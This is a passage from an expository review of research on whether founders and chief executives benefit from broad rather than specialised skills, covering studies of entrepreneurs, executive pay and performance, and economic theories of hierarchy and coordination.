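In the Stanford data, founders made up almost 25 per cent of the highest income bracket and less than 5 per cent of the lowest, which Lazear presents as a successful prediction. But any risky occupation produces some very large incomes, and founders were also overrepresented among the very low ones. Lazear attributes the very low incomes to owners who put their earnings back into the business. The theory also implies that future founders should earn less than their peers while they are still employees, because their best skill is weaker. He found a difference in that direction, but it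 was too small to distinguish from chance.

In a 2010 study of American panel data, Hartog, van Praag and van der Sluis found nearly the reverse of the Stanford pattern. They examined people's cognitive and social abilities instead of their career histories. According to Lechmann and Schnabel, people with more balanced abilities were no more likely to become self-employed, but among the self-employed, they earned more. This evidence is closely relevant to coordinators because it concerns the abilities themselves. However, the finding on entry conflicts with Douhan's study of 19,858 Swedes, which found that people whose abilities differed less from one another were more likely to found firms.

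Bublitz and Noseleit also found that balanced skills went with higher incomes in Germany, and that the gain was larger for entrepreneurs than for employees, as the theory predicts. Åstebro and Thompson, however, found that varied work histories went with lower incomes among Canadian inventors. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Hartog and his colleagues looked at abilities, and Bublitz and Noseleit at skills, while Åstebro and Thompson counted the fields and industries in which people had worked. Someone can work in many industries without becoming good at anything, and such people would lower the average income of those with varied histories without showing what balanced skills are worth.

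*Balanced skills among nascent entrepreneurs* (Stuetzer, Obschonka and Schmitt-Rodermund, 2012) reports some support for balanced skills in promising business projects, before they became established firms with income to measure. Founders at this stage probably do much of the work themselves, so the advantage may come from doing several jobs rather than from choosing and directing other people. It could shrink once the firm can afford specialists.

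### Founders who are not after income

Many people start businesses for reasons other than income. Tegmeier and colleagues argued in 2016 that this is true of most women founders, who tend not to aim for growth, and asked whether the theory still fitted them. They surveyed 1,384 women graduates in Germany, about half of them self-employed.

The data mostly fit the theory. Millan reports that professional training, experience across several industries, and an even spread of confidence in different entrepreneurial abilities all made self-employment more likely, while balanced management experience made it less likely. The confidence measure is the least convincing, because a woman who has run her own business for some years has probably become more confident about all parts of it.

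Women working alone had balanced industry experience more often than women with partners or employees. Lechmann and Schnabel found the same pattern in the general German workforce. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that breadth is chiefly useful for hiring and judging specialists, since those working alone have no employees or partners to judge. The study also can't separate Lazear's theory from a taste for variety. If money is not the main motive, enjoying varied work is one of the more obvious alternatives.

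### How far the studies agree

Millan's survey classifies 13 of 18 studies of the decision to become an entrepreneur as supporting the theory, three as contradicting it and two as mixed. The supporting studies come from the United States, Canada, Switzerland, Sweden, Portugal, the Netherlands, South Korea and China. A pattern found in so many countries is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the claim that people with varied backgrounds are more likely to found firms is well supported.

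This count overstates the support, though. One of the 13 studies compared science graduates with graduates in other subjects among 71 participants in a Stanford workshop, which is a weak test of balanced skills. Several others rely on counts of job changes. Åstebro and Thompson's study of inventors counts as support because the founders had more varied work histories, although the paper offers a rival explanation. Lechmann and Schnabel's study, however, counts as opposition even though it found that the self-employed do more varied work.

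The reason for the pattern is much less certain. It could reflect skills learned in earlier jobs, talents people had from the start, or restlessness, and the methods used to separate these explanations give conflicting results. The evidence that balance makes founders more successful is weaker still. Two studies found higher incomes among more balanced founders, another found lower incomes, and the Stanford data showed no effect. None of this work measured how well founders chose their specialists or settled disputes between them, so the idea that a coordinator needs breadth for those tasks still rests on Lazear's argument about hiring.

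## Are chief executives generalists, and do firms gain from it?

Economists know more about chief executives than about founders. Investors pay consultants to assess candidates, and listed companies publish their chief executives' pay. For decades the Swedish army tested almost every young man in the country, including thousands who later ran companies. Most of this evidence concerns general ability or varied careers. Almost none of it shows whether an executive has balanced skills, which matter in Lazear's theory of founders.

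### What interviewers see in candidates

Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen (2012), in *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?*, used reports on 316 candidates for chief executive, which the consulting firm ghSMART wrote for private equity investors between 2000 and 2006. About half the candidates were being considered for jobs at established companies in buyouts, and the rest for jobs at young companies with venture capital funding. An interviewer spent four hours asking each candidate about their life from childhood onwards, including specific examples of what they had done, and then graded them on 30 characteristics such as brainpower, persistence and listening skills. ghSMART's fee did not depend on whether the client hired the candidate.

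One of the 30 characteristics, "Hires A Players", is close to the skill that Lazear thought founders needed. ghSMART's guidelines give a high mark to someone who picks excellent people 90 per cent of the time and a low mark to someone who does so 25 per cent of the time. The candidates averaged 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 4, the third lowest of the 30, while integrity and work ethic both averaged about 3.6.

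People with high marks for one characteristic usually had high marks for others, so Kaplan and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many related scores. The most important factor had a positive weight on all 30 characteristics, and they interpreted it as general ability. The second contrasted people with good interpersonal skills, such as respect, listening and teamwork, with people who were good at execution, who were fast, aggressive and persistent and did not wait for instructions. A factor like the first could also appear if some interviewers gave higher marks than others, but the main results hardly changed when Kaplan and colleagues allowed for differences between interviewers.

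They then looked at how the 224 candidates who got or kept the job had done. The investors rated 37 of them as successful, 30 as unsuccessful and 14 as mixed. For others, Kaplan and colleagues relied on public events, such as a profitable sale of the company or the removal of the chief executive.

In buyouts, chief executives with more general ability did better, and so did those who leaned towards execution. The investors judged that 93 per cent of chief executives with the top mark for efficiency had succeeded, against 50 per cent of the rest. Persistence and keeping commitments were even more strongly linked to success, while brainpower, strategic vision and creativity had no clear link to it. The investors judged only 32 buyouts, but efficiency, persistence and keeping commitments were still linked to success when Kaplan and colleagues added cases from public sources.

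Results were mixed for the characteristics most closely related to coordinating. Buyout chief executives who held people accountable did better on all three measures of success that Kaplan and colleagues used. Those rated highly for hiring also tended to do better, but the link was weak enough to be chance. This hiring result is the closest any of the research comes to testing whether a coordinator's skill at choosing specialists helps the company.

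The results for venture capital were weaker. Only about half of the characteristics were positively correlated with success, and high teamwork ratings were correlated with failure. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that results are noisier because young companies are riskier, and that these companies need specific knowledge more than general managerial talent. At the glucose patch company, for example, the founder's knowledge of sensors and coatings might matter more than her score on a general assessment.

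Kaplan and Sorensen (2017), in *Are CEOs Different?*, extended the research to more than 2,600 ghSMART assessments, including those of candidates for finance chief, operations chief and other senior jobs. They found the same two factors and two smaller ones, which contrasted charismatic people with analytical people and strategic thinkers with detail-focused managers. Candidates for chief executive had more general ability than the others and leaned towards execution, charisma and strategy. Candidates for finance chief showed the opposite pattern on all four factors.

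Chief-executive candidates therefore lean consistently in one direction on these scales rather than being balanced. But the scales describe temperament and ways of working, and none of the 30 characteristics measures knowledge of a business field such as law or finance. A candidate could be charismatic and strategic and still know equal amounts about chemistry, law and selling.

Interviewers who know that a candidate wants to be chief executive might also give ratings that match their idea of one. To check this, Kaplan and Sorensen followed the candidates for other jobs. Those whose ratings resembled a chief executive's were more likely to become chief executives later, in appointments that did not involve ghSMART.

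Boards and investors seem to choose chief executives for slightly different qualities from those that predict success. Candidates who scored one standard deviation higher on general ability were about 25 per cent more likely to get the job, and those who scored one standard deviation further towards interpersonal skills were about 18 per cent more likely. In the smaller study of buyouts, success was associated with execution skills instead, so interpersonal skills probably help candidates more in getting the job than in doing it.

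### How Swedish executives scored at eighteen

Military service used to be compulsory for Swedish men, and the army tested them at 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the test results of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 to company records for 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men were chief executives at some point in those years.

The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and rated what Adams and colleagues call noncognitive ability, meaning qualities such as independence, persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. They added height because taller people tend to earn more and hold more leadership positions.

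The median chief executive of a large company (at least $1.3 billion in assets) scored higher than 83 per cent of men on cognitive ability and 92 per cent on noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74 per cent. Adams and colleagues combined the three traits into one score, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive. Noncognitive ability got 58 per cent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. On this score, the median large-company chief executive was in the top 5 per cent of the population and the median small-company chief executive was in the top 23 per cent.

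Chief executives of large companies had cognitive scores about level with those of specialists such as physicians, lawyers and engineers, or slightly lower, but they scored higher in noncognitive ability. They scored about half a standard deviation higher than chief executives of small companies in inductive reasoning, but only a quarter of a standard deviation higher in technical understanding. This suggests that larger companies value reasoning that works on any problem more than technical aptitude.

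High scores were far from enough to make someone chief executive of a large company. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. About a third of the men at or above that level worked as managers, including 3,610 who ran smaller companies. Adams and colleagues counted more than 100 high-scoring managers in lower positions for every large-company chief executive. They concluded that the skills that make a chief executive are hard to measure, though ambition and luck would also produce this result.

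The traits explain even less of the pay. Chief executives of large companies earned about 12 times as much as men outside the well-paid professions, and the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of that premium. The rest could partly reflect things the executives learned after the army tested them, and a varied career is one place to learn them.

### The general ability index

Custódio, Ferreira and Matos (2012), in *Generalists versus Specialists*, studied nearly 4,500 people who ran companies in the S&P 1,500, a list of large, medium and small American companies with publicly traded shares, between 1993 and 2007. They collected 32,500 past positions from the executives' résumés and used them to build the general ability index, which combines five facts about a career:

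| What the index records | Weight |
|---|---|
| Number of positions held | 0.268 |
| Number of companies worked for | 0.312 |
| Number of industries worked in | 0.309 |
| Whether the person has been chief executive of another company | 0.218 |
| Whether the person has worked for a company with several divisions | 0.153 |

Each measure is first rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights are then set by principal component analysis, so that the weighted sum captures as much as possible of the variation in all five measures. Someone who is one standard deviation above average on positions, companies and industries, and average on the other two, scores 0.268 + 0.312 + 0.309, or about 0.89.

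The index measures variety of experience, not talent, so someone who did badly at five companies would still get a high score. Michael H. Jordan had one of the highest scores, almost six standard deviations above the average, after working at a division of PepsiCo and then at Westinghouse, the broadcaster CBS and Electronic Data Systems. Michael Dell and John Mackey, who were still running the companies they founded, Dell and Whole Foods, scored in the lowest tenth.

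The index, like Lazear's count of roles, would miss people such as Ruth, the office manager who gained her balanced skills in a single job. It also leaves out jobs at companies that aren't publicly traded.

### The 19 per cent premium

Custódio and colleagues classed executives who scored above each year's median on the index as generalists and those below it as specialists. Generalists earned about 19 per cent more than specialists of similar age, tenure and education at comparable companies, or about $850,000 more a year. Each extra company or industry an executive had worked in went with about 6 per cent more pay. Most of the premium came in shares and share options, where generalists received 23 per cent more, compared with 5 per cent more in salary and bonus.

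The premium was larger where the job was harder or more varied:

- Pay rose by about 27 per cent, or $1.2 million a year, when a company replaced a specialist with a generalist from outside.
- New chief executives with varied careers got a larger premium at companies in distress, which Custódio and colleagues defined as two years of below-median profitability for the industry.
- The premium was also larger at companies that made many acquisitions, and in industries whose sales growth differed sharply from the rest of the economy.
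- It appeared only at companies with several lines of business, and companies with a single line paid no clear premium for variety.

The last result fits the idea that breadth helps with coordination. Companies with several businesses have more kinds of specialist to direct, and they are the ones that pay extra for a broad background.

The premium might still be payment for talent if talented people move around more. Custódio and colleagues tested this in several ways. The premium was about the same at small and large companies, although the most talented executives should end up at the largest ones. It also remained after they accounted for whether executives had attended an Ivy League university or become chief executives young. If the index were picking up inborn talent, executives' scores in 2007 should predict their pay in the 1990s, but they did not.

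They also compared the same person at different times and still found the premium. This check is weaker than it looks, because the index counts only jobs before the current one. A person's score therefore rises mainly when they change companies, and people usually move for more money. Jordan earned $3.1 million in 1997, the year before he left CBS, and $14.9 million in 2004, the year after he joined Electronic Data Systems. His résumé had become slightly more varied, but he had also changed employers while executive pay was rising.

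### Can a career be too varied?

Mueller, Georgakakis and colleagues (2020) argue in *The curse of extremes* that career variety helps only up to a point. They studied the starting pay of chief executives in 197 appointments at large listed companies, because later pay also reflects the power an executive has built up over the board. Starting pay rose with career breadth at first, then fell.

They explain the rising part of the curve by arguing that experience in several companies and industries helps executives process unfamiliar information and makes them attractive to more employers. Beyond some point, each further move leaves less time to master anything, and boards start to see the executive as unable to settle. They expected the penalty for very varied careers to be smaller in jobs that require more information processing, such as those in diversified companies and complex industries,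 and found that the shape of the curve varied with a company's circumstances.

The two findings on pay are compatible. Custódio and colleagues either fitted a straight line or compared the half of executives with more varied careers to the other half. If most executives are on the rising part of the curve, both methods will show a premium for variety and miss the fall at the end. However, a sample of 197 appointments contains few extreme careers, so the evidence for the fall depends on a small number of people.

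### Do the firms do better?

Higher pay for generalists shows how much boards value them. Custódio and colleagues tested whether companies also performed better under generalists, using profit margins, return on equity, share returns and market value relative to assets. They compared each company with itself over time, and compared the three years after a new appointment with the year before it. They found no significant relationship between any of these measures and the index. Boards were also no quicker to remove generalists than specialists after poor results.

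One explanation they give is that generalists are worth their higher pay. If a generalist adds $1 million to profits but could work for many companies, those companies will bid up the generalist's pay by about $1 million, leaving shareholders no better off than with a cheaper specialist. If boards were overpaying fashionable candidates, companies should have performed worse under generalists, but they did not.

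However, this test could not have detected either outcome. Among the diversified companies studied in *Why Do Specialist Managers Run Diversified Firms?* (Babenko, Custodio and Mariano, 2014), those with generalist chief executives had average sales of about $5.2 billion, so a premium of $850,000 is less than 0.02 per cent of sales. A company could waste or earn back that sum many times over without any visible change in its profit margin. Custódio and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise a company's value by 0.016 per cent. They also concede that their tests may lack statistical power.

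Boards appear to be uncertain about generalists too. Liu, Shi and Wei (2019), in *Generalist versus Specialist CEOs*, found that generalists' pay depends more on company performance than specialists' pay does, especially when the executive is less well known or comes from outside. They argue that generalists have more room to overstate their ability, so boards tie more of their pay to results. Directors choosing a coordinator therefore have a problem similar to that of a founder who cannot tell a competent lawyer from a persuasive one.

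This would explain why so much of the premium comes in shares and options. Part of the premium may therefore compensate generalists for taking more risk. When Custódio and colleagues controlled for the share of pay that came as equity, the extra pay associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the index fell from 12 per cent to 7 per cent.

### What generalist executives do differently

Generalists and specialists run companies differently. In HEC Paris' *Firms Should Favor a Jack-of-all-trades CEO, not a Master of One*, the school's Denisa Mindruta describes a study she and three colleagues made of all acquisitions by S&P 1,500 companies over ten years. Generalist chief executives made about one more acquisition every four years than specialists did, and were 60 per cent more likely to buy a company outside their main industry. Specialists preferred to develop businesses internally,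 and when they did buy, they tended to stay in the industry they knew.

Announcements of deals in new industries produced higher stock returns under generalists, while announcements of deals within the industry produced higher returns under specialists. The study therefore doesn't support the article's title, because each type did better at a different kind of deal. Share-price reactions are also only investors' forecasts, and a deal that investors welcome can still go badly.

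Mindruta also cites a 2019 paper in which Custódio, Ferreira and Matos found that generalist chief executives spur innovation, which they measured mainly with patents. They suggested that generalists bring in knowledge from outside the company's field, and that generalists are more willing to take risks because their skills will get them another job if a project fails. Only the first reason is about breadth being useful in the work itself. Mindruta thinks nobody yet knows whether generalists improve performance overall.

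Babenko and colleagues found that specialists ran about 43 per cent of large conglomerates, the diversified companies that should need a generalist most. The share rose from 35 per cent in 1994 to more than 47 per cent in 2006. Since the index divides chief executives at the median, about half count as specialists by definition. If Babenko and colleagues used the same cutoff, conglomerates hire specialists only a little less often than other companies do.

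They explain this with a model of a company that has two divisions and a fixed sum to invest. The manager can see which division has better prospects, but the shareholders cannot. A generalist runs both divisions equally well and puts the money in whichever has better prospects. A specialist is better at running one division and tends to favour it even when the other has better prospects.

Suppose that projects succeed 80 per cent of the time when a specialist runs the familiar division, and 70 per cent of the time when a generalist runs either. A success in the stronger division earns 1. If a success in the weaker division earns 0.9, a specialist who always backs the familiar division averages 0.72 even when that division is the weaker one, slightly more than the 0.70 a generalist averages by backing the stronger one. If a success in the weaker division earns only 0.5, the specialist averages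 0.40 when the familiar division is the weaker one and 0.80 when it is the stronger one. If the two cases are equally likely, the specialist averages 0.60 overall, and the generalist is the better choice.

Generalists are valuable here because they are impartial between divisions, and this advantage grows as the divisions' prospects diverge. But when a weak division is almost worthless, the specialist is the better choice again in the model, because shareholders no longer need to pay the manager to work hard on that division, which makes specialists cheap to employ. In the data, generalists were most common where the divisions' prospects differed moderately, as the model predicts.

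Custódio and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Xuan that supports the assumption of bias. Xuan found that companies with several divisions allocated capital less efficiently when they appointed specialist chief executives. Babenko and colleagues, however, found that conglomerates with generalist and specialist chief executives did not differ significantly in profitability, share returns or market valuation. The generalists earned $5.5 million on average and the specialists $3.0 million, though much of this gap arose because the generalists ran larger companies.

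### Leaders who know the core business

Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership at Bayes Business School in London, argues that organisations do best under leaders with deep knowledge of the core business. In 2011 she studied the 100 highest-ranked American hospitals in each of three fields (cancer, digestive disorders, and heart disease and heart surgery) and found that those run by physicians ranked higher, a statistically significant difference. She also found that research universities did better after appointing highly cited scholars as presidents, and she and her colleagues found that basketball teams won more often under coaches who had been outstanding players.

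Part of Goodall's explanation is that an expert leader has credibility with other experts and understands the conditions they need to work well. She also argues that someone who has done the job to a high standard can recognise others who will. Lazear also started from a leader's need to judge specialists, but he used it to argue for balanced skills. Their conclusions differ because hospitals and start-ups need different mixtures of people.

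In the earlier example of a founder who hires a chemist and a lawyer, some knowledge of both fields was slightly better than perfect knowledge of one. But depth is worth more than breadth when most of the important hires come from one field. Suppose a hospital needs three good doctors and a good finance chief. A physician who always picks good doctors but can only guess about finance gets all four right half the time. A manager who picks well three times in four in every field gets all four right about 32 per cent of the time.

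Goodall compares leaders who have deep knowledge of the core business with leaders who don't, and leaders in both groups may be competent in several fields. Her findings therefore do not show that people who know only one field make better chief executives. Physicians who run hospitals, for example, have usually spent years managing departments and budgets first, so they resemble Daniel, the outstanding chemist with usable scores in the other fields.

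Her evidence on hospitals also covers only a single year. A famous hospital may attract eminent physicians who also want to manage, while a struggling one may turn to a professional manager to repair its finances. Goodall acknowledged that such data cannot establish that physicians are better at running hospitals. Her evidence on universities is stronger because she compared presidents' scholarly records with their universities' later performance.

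### How companies and executives find each other

Companies do not choose their chief executives at random, so it is difficult to show that any type of executive causes better results. Custódio and colleagues found that generalists were more likely to go to companies that were large, diversified, heavily in debt or had poor past profits. A generalist who takes over a failing company may run it well and still leave it less profitable than its competitors. Comparing profits between companies with different types of leader would then make generalists look worse than they are.

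To allow for this, they matched each company run by a generalist with the most similar company run by a specialist, based on characteristics such as size, debt and past profits. The pay premium was 18 per cent, almost the same as before. But matching accounts only for differences that appear in the data. Directors spend hours with each candidate and talk to former colleagues, and they may be paying for qualities they learned about that way.

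Executives also choose companies. Mindruta reports that boards whose directors had varied careers preferred generalist chief executives, and that generalists preferred such boards because they expected support. Generalists made more acquisitions only when they worked with this kind of board. The extra acquisitions may therefore be partly due to the directors, who would have wanted the company to expand no matter whom they hired.

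The succession at General Electric in the early 2000s shows how easy it is to explain after the fact why an executive did or didn't suit a firm. Three executives competed to replace Jack Welch. Jeffrey Immelt got the job, James McNerney left to run the manufacturer 3M, and Robert Nardelli left to run the retailer Home Depot. McNerney did well, while Home Depot's shares lagged behind its competitors'. Custódio and colleagues conclude that Nardelli's general skills were a bad match for retailing, where chief executives tend to have narrower careers. But Nardelli's decisions or strong competitors could also have caused the shares to lag.

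The buyout research has the same problem. Kaplan and colleagues say they have no natural experiment, meaning an event that assigned chief executives to companies for reasons unrelated to the companies' prospects. Investors may have given the most persistent candidates the most promising companies. Kaplan and colleagues did find that, among people of similar ability, those who already ran the company were at best slightly more successful than newcomers. This suggests that knowing a particular company gives its chief executive no great advantage. However, the investors had kept 93 per cent of the existing chief executives they assessed, and had probably avoided companies whose chief executives seemed hopeless.

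If companies choose their leaders well, comparing their results may never show which type of leader is better. Suppose that some conglomerates need a generalist and others need a specialist, as in the model by Babenko and colleagues, and that each board chooses correctly. Both groups would then perform about equally well, just as they would if the type of leader made no difference. Telling these explanations apart would require deliberately giving some companies the wrong type of leader, which no board would agree to.

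## Why does coordinating specialists reward breadth?

Since companies' results may never show whether breadth helps, the alternative is to work out what a coordinator's job requires from the tasks it involves. Lazear did this for the task of judging applicants from several fields. Five other theories start from other tasks, and only two of them imply that the person at the top needs breadth.

### Answering the questions that workers cannot

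In the theory set out in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000), managers exist to help people who are stuck. Some problems at work are common and others are rare, and people can solve only the kinds they have spent time learning about. Anyone who is stuck can ask a colleague, but that uses the colleague's time, and finding out who knows the answer takes effort. Under these conditions, a hierarchy makes good use of what people know. Production workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to people who have learned to solve the rarer ones.

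Suppose the glucose-patch company has fifty assembly workers, and each runs into one fault a day. One fault in a hundred is a rare kind that takes twenty days of training to understand. Training all fifty workers would take 1,000 days of work, and each would use the knowledge about once in a hundred days. If one manager learns it instead, the training takes twenty days and the manager uses it about every other day.

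The number of workers that one manager can serve is called the span of control. It depends on two quantities: F, the share of problems that workers solve themselves, and h, the fraction of a day that the manager spends on each question. If n workers meet one problem a day each, they pass up n(1 − F) questions, and answering them takes hn(1 − F) of the manager's day. The manager has only one day to give, so hn(1 − F) = 1, and therefore:

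span of control = 1/(h(1 − F))

If each question takes the manager a tenth of a day (h = 0.1) and workers solve 80 per cent of problems (F = 0.8), the span is 50. The 50 workers send the manager ten questions a day, which fill the manager's time. If the workers learn to solve 95 per cent, the span rises to 200, because it now takes 200 people to produce ten questions. Halving the time per question, with F still at 0.8, doubles the span from 50 to 100.

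The same arithmetic leads to further layers of management, each handling rarer problems than the one below. Suppose the manager of fifty people can solve three quarters of the questions that reach her. The other quarter, 5 per cent of all problems, goes up another level. That is 2.5 questions a day from her group, or a quarter of a day's work for the person above her, who can therefore manage four such groups, or 200 workers.

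The people at the top of this hierarchy know rarer problems, but they don't necessarily know every field. If all the faults concern the sensor, the top person understands the rarest sensor faults and may be unable to understand a contract. She does not need to know the common faults, because they never reach her. Garicano calls the people above the workers "specialized problem solvers".

When problems come from many fields, the generalist may be at the bottom of the hierarchy. A family doctor treats common complaints from every part of medicine and refers unusual ones to specialists such as cardiologists. Choosing the right specialist takes a little knowledge of each field, but it does not put the family doctor in charge of the specialists.

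In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, their survey of work that uses this kind of model, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that early empirical studies have confirmed many of its main implications. The subjects they list include wage inequality, the growth of firms and international trade, but not whether managers know one field or several.

### Carrying information between fields

Specialists often cannot understand one another. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, built a theory of management on this difficulty. A salesman learns what a client needs and has to tell an engineer, but he can learn only a limited number of words. Each word covers a group of possible problems, and the engineer has to search through the group to find the right one. A vague word therefore costs the engineer more time than a precise one. The expected cost of a vocabulary is

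D = p₁d(n₁) + p₂d(n₂) + … + p_K d(n_K)

where K is the number of words, p is how often the salesman uses a word, n is how many problems the word covers, and d(n) is the cost of searching through that many. The best vocabulary has precise words for frequent problems and vague ones for rare problems.

Suppose the patch company has one office that serves hospitals and another that serves pharmacies, each with a salesperson and an engineer. Customers report three types of fault: the patch comes loose, the reading drifts, or the battery dies. In the hospital office, 80 per cent of faults are loose patches and the other two types make up 10 per cent each. In the pharmacy office, 80 per cent are dead batteries. Each salesperson can learn only two words.

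On its own, the hospital office would use one word for a loose patch and another for everything else. Its engineer would then check one possibility 80 per cent of the time and two otherwise, an average of 1.2. The pharmacy office would do equally well with a word for dead batteries. If the offices have to share a vocabulary, only one of the two common faults can have its own word, and the average across both rises to 1.55.

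The offices might accept this drawback to share work. In an example from Crémer and colleagues, each office has one engineer, who can serve one customer a day. Each office independently gets either no customers or two each day, with equal probability. Working separately, the offices serve an average of one customer a day between them. If an idle engineer can take the other office's second customer, the average rises to 1.5.

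A translator makes this possible without a shared vocabulary. The hospital salesperson describes the extra customer's fault to the translator, who describes it to the pharmacy engineer in terms that the pharmacy engineer understands. Each engineer now gets a third of their customers from the other office, so the words fit their work slightly less well than before, and the average number of checks is 1.43. Suppose that each customer served is worth 100 and the translator costs 5 a day. The two offices' combined daily profit is then:

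| Cost of checking one possibility | Separate vocabularies, no cooperation | Shared vocabulary | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76 | 103.5 | 102 |
| 40 | 52 | 57 | 59 |
| 50 | 40 | 33.8 | 37.5 |

In this example, a shared vocabulary is best when checking costs less than about 29, because vague words then do little harm. A translator is best when checking costs between about 29 and about 47, and above that the offices do better to stop cooperating. A translator who costs more than about 8 a day is never worth hiring.

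Crémer and colleagues found that it is wasteful for departments to learn only a few of each other's words. In their example, one salesman sorts six problems into three pairs, another sorts the same six into two groups of three, and an engineer who talks to both has to learn five words. If all three used the same five words, both salesmen could describe problems more precisely and the engineer would have no more to learn. Crémer and colleagues admit that this result is too strong to be literally true, but they think groups do tend either to share a language or to keep quite separate ones.

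The translator needs only a broad vocabulary. A hospital interpreter can know the words for every organ without being able to treat any of them. Crémer and colleagues expect superiors to know more words than the people below them, and suggest giving the job to whoever can learn the most. They also assume that the translator can identify a client's problem with no effort, or at least with less effort than anyone else. In practice that would take some understanding of both fields, so they are assuming part of the translator's breadth. The translator does not need authority, because the job is only to pass on information.

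In their most striking example of failed communication, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in a no-fly zone over Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing everyone inside. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and the Army did not, so the fighter pilots expected no American helicopters in the zone, and the helicopter pilots did not think they were breaking a rule. The two services also understood the abbreviation for "area of responsibility" in opposite ways. An agreed dictionary could have prevented these misunderstandings just as well as a translator.

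Companies have replaced translators with shared vocabularies. In 1994, Microsoft's business units each classified their financial data in their own way, and the company had eighteen personnel databases. Robert Herbold, then its chief operating officer, introduced common categories and reported that managers could now make quick decisions by themselves. The head of the German business had objected that his own system captured the nuances of the German market, and losing those nuances is the loss of precision that the theory describes. Herbold was judging his own project, but a case study of the B-2 bomber found a similar effect. The four companies that designed the bomber shared one engineering database and a strict set of rules for describing parts, and the study found that this limited "the need for a single hierarchical authority".

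Crémer and colleagues predict that cheaper information technology will lead to greater use of common vocabularies and fewer layers of management. They cite evidence of both trends but acknowledge that it does not show that one caused the other.

### Deciding whose plan goes ahead

People who understand each other perfectly can still want to use the same factory for different things. In *On the Design of Hierarchies*, Hart and Moore (2005) asked who should then decide how to use it. Their model has several assets, such as a factory and a sales force, and people whose job is to think of ways to use them. A specialist thinks about one asset, while a coordinator thinks about using several together, for example to sell a new kind of patch in a new country.

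Each person may or may not have an idea, and only one idea can go ahead on each asset. Every asset has a chain of command, and the most senior person in it who has an idea decides how the asset is used. A coordinator's idea is worth nothing unless she controls all the assets it needs, so a specialist who has a plan for one of them, such as a factory, and outranks her there can block her.

Suppose there are two assets, each with a specialist who has an idea worth 10 half the time. A coordinator has an idea only a fifth of the time, but it is worth 25 and needs both assets. If she ranks above both specialists, her ideas add 5 on average and theirs add 8, in the four fifths of cases when she has none, for a total of 13. If she ranks below them, the specialists produce their full 10, but she gets both assets only when neither specialist has an idea, which adds 1.25. That total is only 11.25,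 so she should rank above them.

If her ideas are worth only 13, putting her below the specialists yields slightly more on average than putting her in charge, 10.65 against 10.6. However, the company would do better still by making her a third specialist, which raises the average to 12.5. A coordinator who has ideas less often than specialists do is worth employing only if the ideas are very valuable, and in that case she should be in charge. Hart and Moore compare this to tennis, where a player who has both a risky fast serve and a safe slow one should try the fast one first.

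Hart and Moore extended the result to any number of people and assets, provided that people with a wider remit have ideas less often. This condition seems reasonable for people who plan a whole company's direction, since a new direction is not a routine discovery. When the condition fails, a coordinator may belong below the specialists. Hart and Moore suggest the example of an alliance between two firms, where the person who looks for ways to work together may rank below both bosses.

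They also considered "multifaceted specialists", people who look after several assets but have ideas about only one at a time. With two such people, the best arrangement may be for each to outrank the other on different assets. In this theory, someone who knows a lot about several fields but never combines them is therefore not a coordinator and has no special claim to be in charge.

A coordinator's breadth here means the number of assets she is responsible for. It doesn't mean her range of skills, because for most of their results Hart and Moore assume that everyone is equally good at every task. With four people and the same probabilities as above, the company should split into two independent firms if a coordinator's idea is worth less than about 24. Between about 24 and 28, two coordinators should rank above two specialists. Above 28, all four people should be coordinators. A real company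 could not turn its chemists into strategic planners, and it would still need somebody to make the patches.

The founder of the patch company would qualify for the top of this hierarchy even if she knew no chemistry, as long as she could overrule the chemists. In the model, she also never has to assess anyone else's idea, because whenever she has an idea of her own, she acts on it. Hart and Moore justify this with cases where people have no time to compare ideas, such as officers in the middle of a battle, or where each is too stubborn to listen. They point out that if people shared a goal and could discuss their ideas, the person in charge would simply choose the best one. The founder is in that position when the chemists and lawyers disagree about a thicker coating. Knowing something about both fields would help her judge their ideas, but the model leaves out that kind of judgment.

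### Who rises to the top

In *Who gets to the top?*, Ferreira and Sah (2012) distinguish people by what they know and how broad their knowledge is, whereas many explanations of who reaches the top rank managers on a single scale of talent. Specialists have deeper expertise in fewer areas, and how hard it is for two people to communicate depends on who they are. Ferreira and Sah conclude that people higher up a hierarchy have broader expertise, and that leaders are broader in organisations that are more complex or face more unpredictability.

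A simple example, which is not their model, shows why unpredictability matters. Suppose a boss understands a report only as well as she knows its subject, and reports come from chemistry, engineering, law and sales. A chemist understands all of a chemistry report but only a fifth of any other, while a generalist understands 60 per cent of each. If nine reports in ten concern chemistry, the chemist understands 92 per cent of the material and is the better boss. If all four subjects are equally common, she understands only 40 per cent and the generalist is better. They understand the same amount when half the reports concern chemistry. A company that can't predict which field its next problem will come from is therefore safer with the generalist.

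The best chemist would be the natural choice to run the chemistry department, and eventually the company, if rank depended only on talent. But if breadth matters separately, the best chemist may be the wrong choice, and the person promoted may be worse than her subordinates at each of their jobs. Ferreira and Sah argue that no single quality can explain why people end up at different levels. The Swedish army's tests also pointed to more than one kind of ability, but they did not measure breadth of knowledge.

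The pay of American chief executives fits the theory better, because varied careers earned a premium only at companies with several lines of business, which are more complex. But specialists also run many large conglomerates, so breadth looks more like an advantage that companies can weigh against others than a requirement for the job.

Better communication technology also makes the leader broader, according to Ferreira and Sah, while Crémer and colleagues predict that easier access to information removes the need for translators. Both could be right if common databases replace the middle managers who used to pass messages between departments, so that the chief executive deals with more departments directly. Crémer and colleagues cite evidence that the number of people reporting directly to American chief executives has risen.

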